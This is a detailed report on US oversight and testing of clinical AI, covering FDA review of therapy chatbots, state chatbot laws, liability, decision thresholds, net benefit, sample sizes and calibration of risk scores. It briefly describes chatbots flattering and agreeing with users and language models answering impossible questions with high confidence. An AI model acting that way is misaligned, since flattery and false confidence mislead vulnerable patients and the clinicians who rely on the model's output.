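The November 20, 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the FDA has still not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorization. Some companies report that they have run or are running randomized trials. Experts told the GAO that the field needs more high-quality studies and that it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care. The GAO also warns that no single setting turns off a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, because the tendency depends on many settings, some controlled by the company and some by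 the user.

In its 2025 summary, the FDA wrote that none of its more than 1,200 authorized AI devices was for mental health. But the agency's own list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism, as Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page on the website of the app maker Veisund. The FDA has also made a narrower claim, that none of the devices is a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. This was still true in September 2026, when the list had grown to 1,614 authorizations, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*.

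### The FDA panel's hypothetical therapy chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how the agency should evaluate a hypothetical AI therapist. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product as a prescription chatbot, built on a language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. It is meant to treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, and patients use it alone at home. The patient in the scenario has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software.

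The members saw benefits in earlier and wider access, especially in rural areas, but asked for stronger evidence than many digital products have. They were wary of trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list, because almost any attention can look effective compared with no treatment. They wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression survey, including how well patients function in daily life.

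The committee also asked for false-negative rates for safety events. If 50 people in a trial tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it responds properly to 45 of them, the false-negative rate is 10%. The trial's average depression score could still improve, so a company that reported only the average would hide the five misses.

Committee members suggested testing chatbots in steps, starting with clinicians watching. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had improved symptoms in a randomized trial in which staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when needed. That result applies to the chatbot with this supervision, so a company that removes the staff has to test it again.

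Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described language models that fail to detect that a question is wrong or impossible to answer and still express high confidence. The committee later considered an over-the-counter chatbot that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. Members said it would need close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive trial data, and a way to stop or escalate care when it detects high risk or uncertainty. A chatbot can do the last of these only if its uncertainty estimates are reliable. The committee did not say how reliable they must be. In 2024 it had advised reporting "measurement uncertainty" and hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up), also without giving a figure.

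Members wanted manufacturers to monitor released products for drift, overuse and gradual expansion beyond the intended use, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They also wanted prescribers to be able to see how patients use the product. The label would state who can prescribe the product, what it is for, how the company showed that it works, where to turn in a crisis, and that it is not a human therapist. Several members also wanted the label to include the name of the foundation model. For anyone aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted large trials run by specialists and was very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

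Moen found that the FDA had published no follow-up specific to mental health by late September 2026, although the agency's August discussion paper covers generative AI devices in general.

### State laws, and why the counts differ

US states have moved faster, and published counts of their laws differ because they use different criteria. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws on AI therapy, including only laws that Moen could read on an official source. That list leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, which permits therapy chatbots under conditions. Tennessee is on both lists, though its law only stops companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Idaho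 passed a similar law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, but is on neither list.

A separate group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for company. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with such laws, which are in effect in New York, California and Hawaii and due to take effect in the other nine in 2027. The broadest totals are a poor measure of therapy regulation. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 29 new laws in 20 states, but these include rules on how insurers and hospitals use AI, and only seven of the states regulated consumer chatbots.

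Sources also disagree on when Rhode Island's ban takes effect. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives January 1, 2027, while Moen says it has been in force since June 22, 2026. A company with users there should assume the earlier date until a lawyer has checked.

#### Bans on AI therapy: Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that is not presented as therapy. A wellness app might rely on the last exemption, so how its maker describes it matters here as much as it does at the FDA.

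Under the Act, therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The Act's list of licensed professionals does not include physicians, so it is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists.

The Illinois Act prohibits a chatbot that matched human therapists in a large trial just as it prohibits an untested one, and it makes no exception for a product the FDA has authorized. Its ban on detecting mental states appears to cover even a well-calibrated tool that warns a therapist of suicide risk in a client's words. The argument for such a law is that a state can enforce it without judging test results, but the law also removes a reason for developers to produce good results.

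California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2026. Before the veto, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

#### Crisis protocols: California

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, according to the text on GovBuddy. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also disclose that it is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

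California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state will publish the data. It also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." This comes close to a performance requirement but sets no limit on how many cases the methods may miss.

The yearly reports will not show the miss rate either. Suppose one company refers 5,000 of the 5,500 users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and another refers 5,000 of 20,000. Both would report 5,000 referrals. A third company could report the same total by sending the hotline number to people who had only mentioned a bad day at work.

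An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information, since it required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a later legislative analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes.

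New York's law requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*. In October 2026 the state also banned "unsafe" chatbot behavior with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A duty to detect is easier to test than a duty to have a protocol, because an examiner can send the chatbot a set of crisis messages and count how many lead to a referral.

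#### Disclosure, with an optional testing duty: Utah

Utah permits mental-health chatbots but regulates their use. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500.

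The law defines a mental-health chatbot partly by what "a reasonable person would believe" it can do. A company that calls its product a wellness coach can still be covered if conversations with the product resemble those with a therapist and users would reasonably expect it to help them manage depression. Tools that only play scripted exercises or connect users to a human therapist are exempt.

The law's mandatory provisions require no evidence of performance, but the law gives suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of practising without a licence. To use this defence, a supplier must have filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, responds in real time to a risk of physical harm, and arranges regular objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy. It must also describe testing, before release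 and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed professional.

That comparison is demanding if a supplier takes it seriously. If ordinary therapy seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 people, a company would have to follow about 3,000 chatbot users and find no such harm to show with 95% confidence that its chatbot did no worse. Utah's law does not specify how to measure the risk, and the supplier files its policy rather than its results. Still, this is the clearest testing standard in the three statutes, and a company outside Utah could use it as a starting point for its own acceptance criteria.

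#### Complying in one state is not enough

Quartz (2026) points out that a chatbot can follow Utah's disclosure rules and still provide therapy illegally in Illinois. Texas and Pennsylvania have also pursued chatbot companies under consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules that predate these products. In California, a man's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore be sued over medical advice even if it never offered such advice as a service.

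### Professional and reporting standards

Professional bodies ask for more evidence than the states do, but have less power to require it. The most relevant guidance for hospitals came in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, check it on local patients before use, and keep monitoring it.

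The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) addresses the public as well as clinicians and companies. It attributes the popularity of chatbots partly to the shortage of therapists and the number who do not accept insurance. It advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified professional and calls for rigorous trials.

In June 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should come with safety and efficacy data and explain their output in terms a physician can use. According to the Advisory Board, the AMA called on Congress a year later to act on young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice. In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published more than 40 recommendations, mainly for governments and developers, on large multimodal models, which include chatbots.

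Two further standards list what researchers should include when they publish a study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, such as the sepsis score. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies of a decision-support tool in live care.

| Standard | On uncertainty | On recommendations | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Local validation and monitoring, with no limit for calibration error | Checks for bias; confidential reports of safety events | Nobody while it stays voluntary; the Joint Commission could add it to its accreditation rules |
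| American Psychological Association | Trials of safety and effectiveness, with no standard for stated confidence | No replacement of professional care | Nobody |
| AMA policy | Safety and efficacy data; explanations a physician can interpret | Support for the physician's judgment, not a substitute | Nobody; the AMA lobbies for it |
| WHO guidance | Accuracy and reliability suited to a defined task | Safeguards against over-reliance; independent audits after release | Governments that adopt it |
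| TRIPOD+AI | Performance measures, including calibration, with confidence intervals | The model's purpose and intended users | Journals |
| DECIDE-AI | Errors and malfunctions in use | How often users departed from the advice, and why | Journals |

Of these, TRIPOD+AI has the most direct item on calibration, and DECIDE-AI has the most useful one on recommendations, a record of when doctors rejected a tool's advice and why. That record shows a deployer where the advice does not fit real patients. But both standards govern only what researchers report, so they could publish terrible calibration and still comply in full. Journals also enforce such checklists unevenly. Calibration has been on the TRIPOD checklist since 2015, yet most of the kidney-injury studies described earlier did not report it.

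A hospital can give these standards more force by requiring a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist in its purchase contract and withholding payment until it receives one.

### What a clinician answers for

In a US malpractice case, the main question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague in the same field would have, even when an AI output was involved. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to doctors who follow or reject AI recommendations. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is most at risk of liability when it departed from usual care. If it matched usual care, the doctor is probably not liable, even though the patient was harmed. A doctor who rejects a correct but unusual recommendation and gives standard treatment is probably not liable either. Price, Gerke and Cohen reasoned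 from general malpractice principles and expected the answers to change if using AI became part of usual care.

This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using it this way loses some of the benefit, because AI helps most when it is right and the doctor would have been wrong.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a rationale for it. Following the recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who consults AI and then decides against its recommendation should record why. The federation's advice is not binding, but the state boards it represents can suspend a licence.

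Most sepsis alerts are false, so a doctor who examines the patient, finds no sign of infection and withholds antibiotics has often made the right decision. If sepsis appears the next day, the doctor has to defend the examination and the note explaining the choice. A doctor who dismissed the alert without examining the patient, or gave antibiotics only because the score was 60, has a much weaker defense. The hospital may share the blame if it knew that the score is not a percentage and did not tell its staff.

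Illinois therapists who use AI, even for record-keeping, keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use." Nevada requires therapists to review any AI output independently, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. If software adds a false symptom to a session note and the therapist signs it, the therapist is responsible for the error.

The developers' share of this burden is still in dispute. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Jacobson said developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily replied that liability usually falls on deployers, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. AMA policy would place liability on whoever is best able to know the risks and prevent the harm. By that test, the developer should be liable for a model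 that is overconfident everywhere, and the hospital for a threshold that does not suit its patients.

A prescribed chatbot would expose doctors to a new risk. The FDA's committee wanted prescribers to see how patients use the product, but a doctor who can see this information may have to explain why nobody read it. Brooke Trainum, who spoke at the meeting about the effects on clinicians, warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. Before a clinic prescribes such a product, it should decide who reads the alerts, how quickly, and what happens at night.

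## Setting the acceptable error rates before testing

Regulators and professional bodies have left deployers to set the acceptable error rates. A deployer has to set them before testing, because a team that has already seen its system miss 8% of emergencies can easily persuade itself that 10% was always acceptable.

### From intended use to a decision

A tool's intended use seldom specifies what anyone should do with its output. "Identifies adult inpatients at risk of sepsis" could mean that a nurse examines the patient, a doctor orders blood cultures, or someone starts antibiotics. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, starts with the question of what decision a tool changes, and warns that a tool without a linked action is rarely ready for practice.

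Once the deployer has named the decision, it can list the harm from each kind of error. A false alarm that leads to an examination takes perhaps ten minutes of a nurse's time, while one that leads to a course of antibiotics exposes the patient to side effects and encourages resistant bacteria. A missed case delays treatment either way. A hospital may therefore want two thresholds on the same sepsis score, a low one for examining the patient and a higher one for giving antibiotics.

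### Turning harms into a threshold

Suppose a clinic wants to offer an app that advises people with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department. Let C_FP be the harm from a needless visit (a false positive) and C_FN the harm from a missed emergency (a false negative). Both can be measured in any common unit, since only their ratio matters.

If a person's probability of having an emergency is p, a visit will be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of going is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of staying at home is p × C_FN. Going is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

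p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the clinic judges a missed emergency to be 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Among 100 people who each have a 5% risk, sending everyone in causes 95 needless visits, while keeping everyone at home misses 5 emergencies, which count as much as 5 × 19 = 95 needless visits. At 5% the two choices are equally bad, and at any higher risk the visit is better.

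Few clinicians can name such a ratio when asked directly. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) work it out from the most people a doctor would test to find one case. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

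Trial data can sometimes supply part of the answer. In another of their examples, a preventive drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. Only people whose heart attack risk is above 10% gain from the drug, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. C_FN is therefore the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the disease's full harm. If a hospital's staff take an hour to respond to sepsis alerts, each alert prevents less harm and the threshold should be higher.

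A common shortcut is to pick the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this shortcut in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

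### What poor calibration does to the threshold

The 5% rule works only if the stated risks match the real ones. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by 10. The AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is now given a risk of 4%. In the chest-pain app, the same fault would tell someone with a 40% chance of an emergency to stay home. If the app overstated every risk tenfold, it would send in people whose real risk was 1%.

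*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out that errors close to the threshold do the most damage. If the threshold is 5%, stating an 8% risk as 4% reverses the advice, but stating a 60% risk as 80% does not change it. A clinic should therefore set its strictest calibration limit around the threshold, even if the app is less accurate at high risks.

A hospital that wants a 5% risk threshold for Epic's sepsis alert has to check its own records for the score at which about 5% of patients turned out to have sepsis. It cannot set the alert at 5, because the score is not a percentage.

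### Net benefit

To judge the app on a whole group of patients, the clinic can calculate its *net benefit*, which credits the app for each emergency it catches and subtracts a penalty for each needless visit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of emergencies the app sends in (true positives), FP is the number of needless visits, n is the number of people and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 needless visits offset the benefit of catching one emergency.

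The table compares two invented apps on 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 of whom have an emergency.

| Strategy | Emergencies sent in | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Correct decisions | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Send everybody | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 52.6 |
| App A | 90 | 10 | 210 | 78% | 78.9 |
| App B | 50 | 50 | 10 | 94% | 49.5 |

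App B makes the most correct decisions, but the clinic would do better to send everybody in than to use it. App A is wrong far more often, but mostly because it sends people in needlessly, which is less harmful than missing an emergency. Its net benefit equals that of finding 79 emergencies with no needless visits. Compared with sending everybody in, using App A is equivalent to avoiding 500 needless visits while missing no emergencies.

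Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains why a system loses to one of these default strategies. A system beats sending nobody only if the emergency rate among the people it sends in is above the threshold. It beats sending everybody only if the rate among the people it keeps at home is below the threshold. App B keeps 940 people at home, and 50 of them (5.3%) have an emergency. This is just over the 5% threshold, so App B does not beat sending everybody. App A keeps 700 people at home, and 10 of them (1.4%) have an emergency.

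An app that understates risk is prone to App B's failure because it keeps people at home when their real risk is above the threshold. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated model can beat both default strategies and still do much less good than it would after correction.

The net benefit calculation treats any gain as worth having because it leaves out the work of running the system. It also gives every false alarm the same weight, although staff who have had a hundred of them may start to ignore the true ones. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a gain would justify the effort.

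*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that net benefit suits a yes-or-no outcome tied to one action. It does not suit a diagnostic assistant that returns five possible diseases and a list of tests, so the deployer needs a separate criterion for each of the assistant's tasks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggests tasks that could each have a criterion, including gathering relevant information, identifying suitable treatments, recognising urgent cases and responding to new facts.

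### When patients and hospitals weigh harms differently

Someone has to decide how many needless treatments to accept for each necessary one, and reasonable people will choose different numbers. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed risk thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two necessary ones.

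Acceptable error rates also depend on the patient and on local conditions. In the prostate example, a man with young children may want a biopsy at a level of risk where an older man would rather not have one. A needless visit to the emergency department does more harm when the department is full.

The usual response is to agree on a range of thresholds instead of a single one, and to calculate net benefit across it. A graph of the results is called a *decision curve*. If one system has the highest net benefit over the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. In the table above, App A beats the alternatives for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is between 5 and 69 times as bad as a needless visit. A clinic whose doctors give answers between 9 and 49 can choose App A without resolving their disagreement. If their answers ran from 2 to 20, App B would be the better choice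 for those at the low end.

The harms should determine the range of thresholds before anyone looks at how the model performs. Vickers and colleagues describe researchers who reverse this order by finding that a model does well at thresholds of 30% to 40% and then recommending those thresholds to patients.

Even a range of weights can reflect the interests of whoever chooses it. An insurer that pays for emergency visits has a reason to emphasize their cost, while a software company that pays for none of them and fears lawsuits over missed emergencies has a reason to play it down. The deployer should include patients in setting the weights and record who took part. It can also show users their estimated risk and let them decide, provided the estimate is well calibrated.

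### How many test cases a safety claim needs

Deployers often want to claim that the most dangerous failures occur at a rate below some limit, such as 1%. Even a test that finds no such failures supports that claim only if it included enough cases.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the system gets through 300 cases without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n cases with no failures is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and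 showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 460 cases.

A small test can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one crisis out of 1,000, it has a 74% chance of handling 300 test crises without giving any.

Several things can make a test smaller than it looks:

- Only relevant cases count. To measure missed emergencies the tester needs 300 emergencies, and if one patient in ten has one, that means about 3,000 patients.
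- The cases have to be independent. Thirty stories in ten wordings each are closer to 30 cases than to 300.
- Each group needs its own count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule separately to age and gender groups in drug safety. If only 30 of the 300 cases involve teenagers, the upper bound for teenagers is about 10%.
- The judge has to notice failures. If a reviewer, human or AI, catches only half of them, a clean result on 300 cases supports a bound of about 2%, not 1%.

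Requiring a perfect score also fails many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same claim. With 1,000 cases, the tester can accept up to four failures, and the same system passes about 95% of the time. The deployer must fix the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence in it.

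### Compared with whom?

An acceptable error rate is easier to defend if it is set by comparison with the care patients would get without the system. Suppose that, on the same chest-pain cases, a typical family doctor misses 6% of emergencies, a typical cardiologist 3% and a panel of experts 1%. An app that misses 4% is better than the family doctor and worse than the others. If half of the people with emergencies would otherwise have stayed at home, even an app that misses 30% is better than no care.

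The FDA's discussion paper leaves open whether the reference should be a panel or a median clinician. Digital Health Insights reports that the agency also asks whether the reference doctor should be a generalist or a specialist. The outlet adds that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability or satisfy patients who doubt the tools.

The argument for using the typical clinician as the standard is that patients already accept that level of care, and a stricter standard could keep out a tool that would improve it. But different doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch them, whereas a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that runs it. Matching the average error rate is not enough if the system's errors cluster in one kind of patient. The comparison is also unfair if the doctor sees only a typed summary and cannot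 examine the patient or ask questions.

For hospital tools, current practice is usually the right comparator. Hoessly argues that where a hospital already uses an established risk model, a new one has to beat that model, not just the default strategies. For a diagnostic assistant, the equivalent comparison is between doctors with the tool and doctors without it.

The dispute is sharpest over mental-health chatbots. Their makers can argue that many users would otherwise get no help, like the patient in the FDA panel's scenario who refused therapy. RAPS reports that the panel still hesitated to recommend the product for people at risk of severe depression or suicide without a clinician's oversight.

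The panel's caution is justified. "No care" is a fair comparator for mild distress if the company can show that its users have no alternative, but it is a poor one for a suicidal user, who could have called a free crisis line. A chatbot that keeps that person talking may replace better help, so the company should compare its crisis responses with those of trained counsellors.

### Writing down the pass mark

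The clinic's criteria for the chest-pain app might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an adult with new chest pain goes to the emergency department today |
| Weights | A missed emergency is 9 to 49 times as bad as a needless visit, so thresholds run from 2% to 10% |
| Net benefit | Higher than sending everybody, sending nobody, and the clinic's current telephone line, at every threshold in the range |
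| Calibration | Of people given a risk of about 5%, between 3% and 7% have an emergency |
| Obvious danger | At most four failures to send the person in, across 1,000 independent cases with clear warning signs |

Van Calster and colleagues would object to popular fixed minimums such as "catch at least 90% of cancers". The threshold needed to meet such a minimum can vary widely with how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises, so the minimum has no basis in the harms of the errors. In the earlier example, if the clinic required an app to catch 95% of emergencies, it would have to reject App A and send everybody in, which is worse by the clinic's own weights.

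The limit on obvious danger is also a fixed minimum, but it is easier to justify. When someone describes crushing chest pain and fainting, the risk is far above any threshold in the range, so staying at home is wrong whichever weights the clinic chose. Net benefit is the better guide for less clear cases.

If the app fails, the developer can correct it and the clinic can test it again, but the retest must use new cases. A team that has studied the failures can fix those particular answers without making the app safer for future patients.

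## Checking and correcting the calibration of risk scores

The clinic cannot check the chest-pain app's calibration limit on a single patient, because that patient either has an emergency or does not. It has to collect many patients for whom the app estimated about a 5% risk of an emergency and count how many had one. Hospitals can test a sepsis score the same way, and if the stated and observed risks differ, they can often correct the score without rebuilding it.

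### Choosing the records

The records should come from patients like those on whom the hospital will use the score. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, add that the score may use only information available at the moment of prediction. For example, a test of a score meant for use before surgery cannot include measurements from the operation. Whoever decides which patients had the condition should not know what the score predicted. The simplest way to select records is to include every eligible patient over a set period.

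Selecting sick and healthy patients separately makes a sample unsuitable for comparing predicted risks with observed rates. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 53 of 157 patients (34%) had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% of emergency patients with a suspected infection. A model fitted to such a sample will overstate the risk for ordinary patients, even if it ranks them well by risk.

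When a score updates every 15 minutes, the hospital also has to decide which of a patient's many scores to test. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two methods on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. They first took one score per stay, using the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. With this method, 14.5% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.86. They then tested the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only 4% of alerts were correct, and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

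The first method depends on hindsight, since nobody at the bedside knows when the last eight hours before sepsis have begun. The second is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. A hospital should therefore specify both the outcome and a time limit, such as "sepsis within eight hours", before it compares anything.

A calibration check also needs enough cases. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it to measure calibration precisely. If 2.9% of patients have sepsis, as in Dutta and colleagues' study, finding 200 cases takes about 6,900 hospital encounters.

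### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

Suppose a hospital runs a score on 1,000 past patients and groups them by the risk it gave.

| Stated risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 18 | 3% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 36 | 12% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 84 | 8.4% |

The score overstates the risk in every group. Whether that matters depends on the action threshold. If the threshold is 15%, the score flags all 300 patients in the middle group, even though their real risk is 12%. Of these patients, 36 have the condition, but a 15% threshold implies that finding them is not worth 264 false alarms, so the alerts are needless.

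A *calibration plot* graphs the same comparison, with stated risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated score lie on the diagonal, and here all three fall below it. Real scores take many values, so analysts often sort patients by stated risk into ten equal groups and plot one point for each.

Riley and colleagues show that those ten points can miss a model's worst errors. They used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Most patients had a low risk, so nine of the ten groups fell below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The model erred most at higher stated risks, where the plot had no points. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a smooth curve fitted to individual patients, with a band showing its uncertainty. The band matters when numbers are small. In the example above,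 30 events among 100 patients are consistent with a true rate from about 21% to 40%, but not with the stated 50%.

### Four measures and their blind spots

| Measure | Calculation | Ideal | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio | Observed events divided by the sum of the stated risks | 1 | 84/140 = 0.60 | Overstated and understated risks that cancel out |
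| Calibration slope | How steeply real risk rises as stated risk rises | 1 | 0.89 | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 or 0) | 0 | 0.076 | Whether poor calibration or poor discrimination caused the error |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by group size | 0 | 0.056 | The direction of the error, and large errors in small groups |

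The ECE in the example is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056, so the stated risk is wrong by 5.6 percentage points on average. The result depends on how the analyst forms the groups.

The slope needs log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. The analyst fits this equation to the patients' outcomes:

log-odds of the real risk = α + β × log-odds of the stated risk

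β is the slope. If it is below 1, the stated risks are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. In the example, the slope is close to 1 although the score predicted 56 events that never happened.

Riley and colleagues give real cases of both failures. Their heart attack model had an excellent O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72, because it exaggerated the high risks. A model for the return of breast cancer had an acceptable slope of 1.10, but 27% more patients relapsed than it predicted. Researchers often overlook that the slope can be acceptable even when the predicted risks are too low overall. Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope presented it as a measure of calibration.

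The Brier score means little without a baseline. If the hospital gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 8.4%, the Brier score would be 0.077. The example's score of 0.076 is barely better, even though its risk scores separate low-risk from high-risk patients fairly well. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, giving everyone a risk of 1% earns a Brier score of 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the predictions don't help identify which patients are at higher risk.

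A low ECE can mislead in the same way. Dutta and colleagues treated Epic's sepsis score as a percentage and found an ECE of 0.05. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a score of zero for every patient would have had a lower ECE of 0.029.

### Why calibration breaks at another hospital

Suppose a developer builds a sepsis risk score at a hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis. Among patients there with a certain combination of fever, pulse and blood results, 10% have it. At a second hospital, only 3% of patients have sepsis. The combination is as common among septic patients as at the first hospital, and as common among patients without sepsis, but half as many patients are septic, so the real risk for a patient with the combination is about 5%. The score still gives 10%. It ranks patients as well as before, so the AUROC does not reveal the problem.

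A hospital cannot tell from its disease rate alone whether a model will overstate or understate its patients' risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, built at 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overstated the risk in Innsbruck, Austria, even though 44% of patients there had the disease and it might have been expected to understate the risk. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63.

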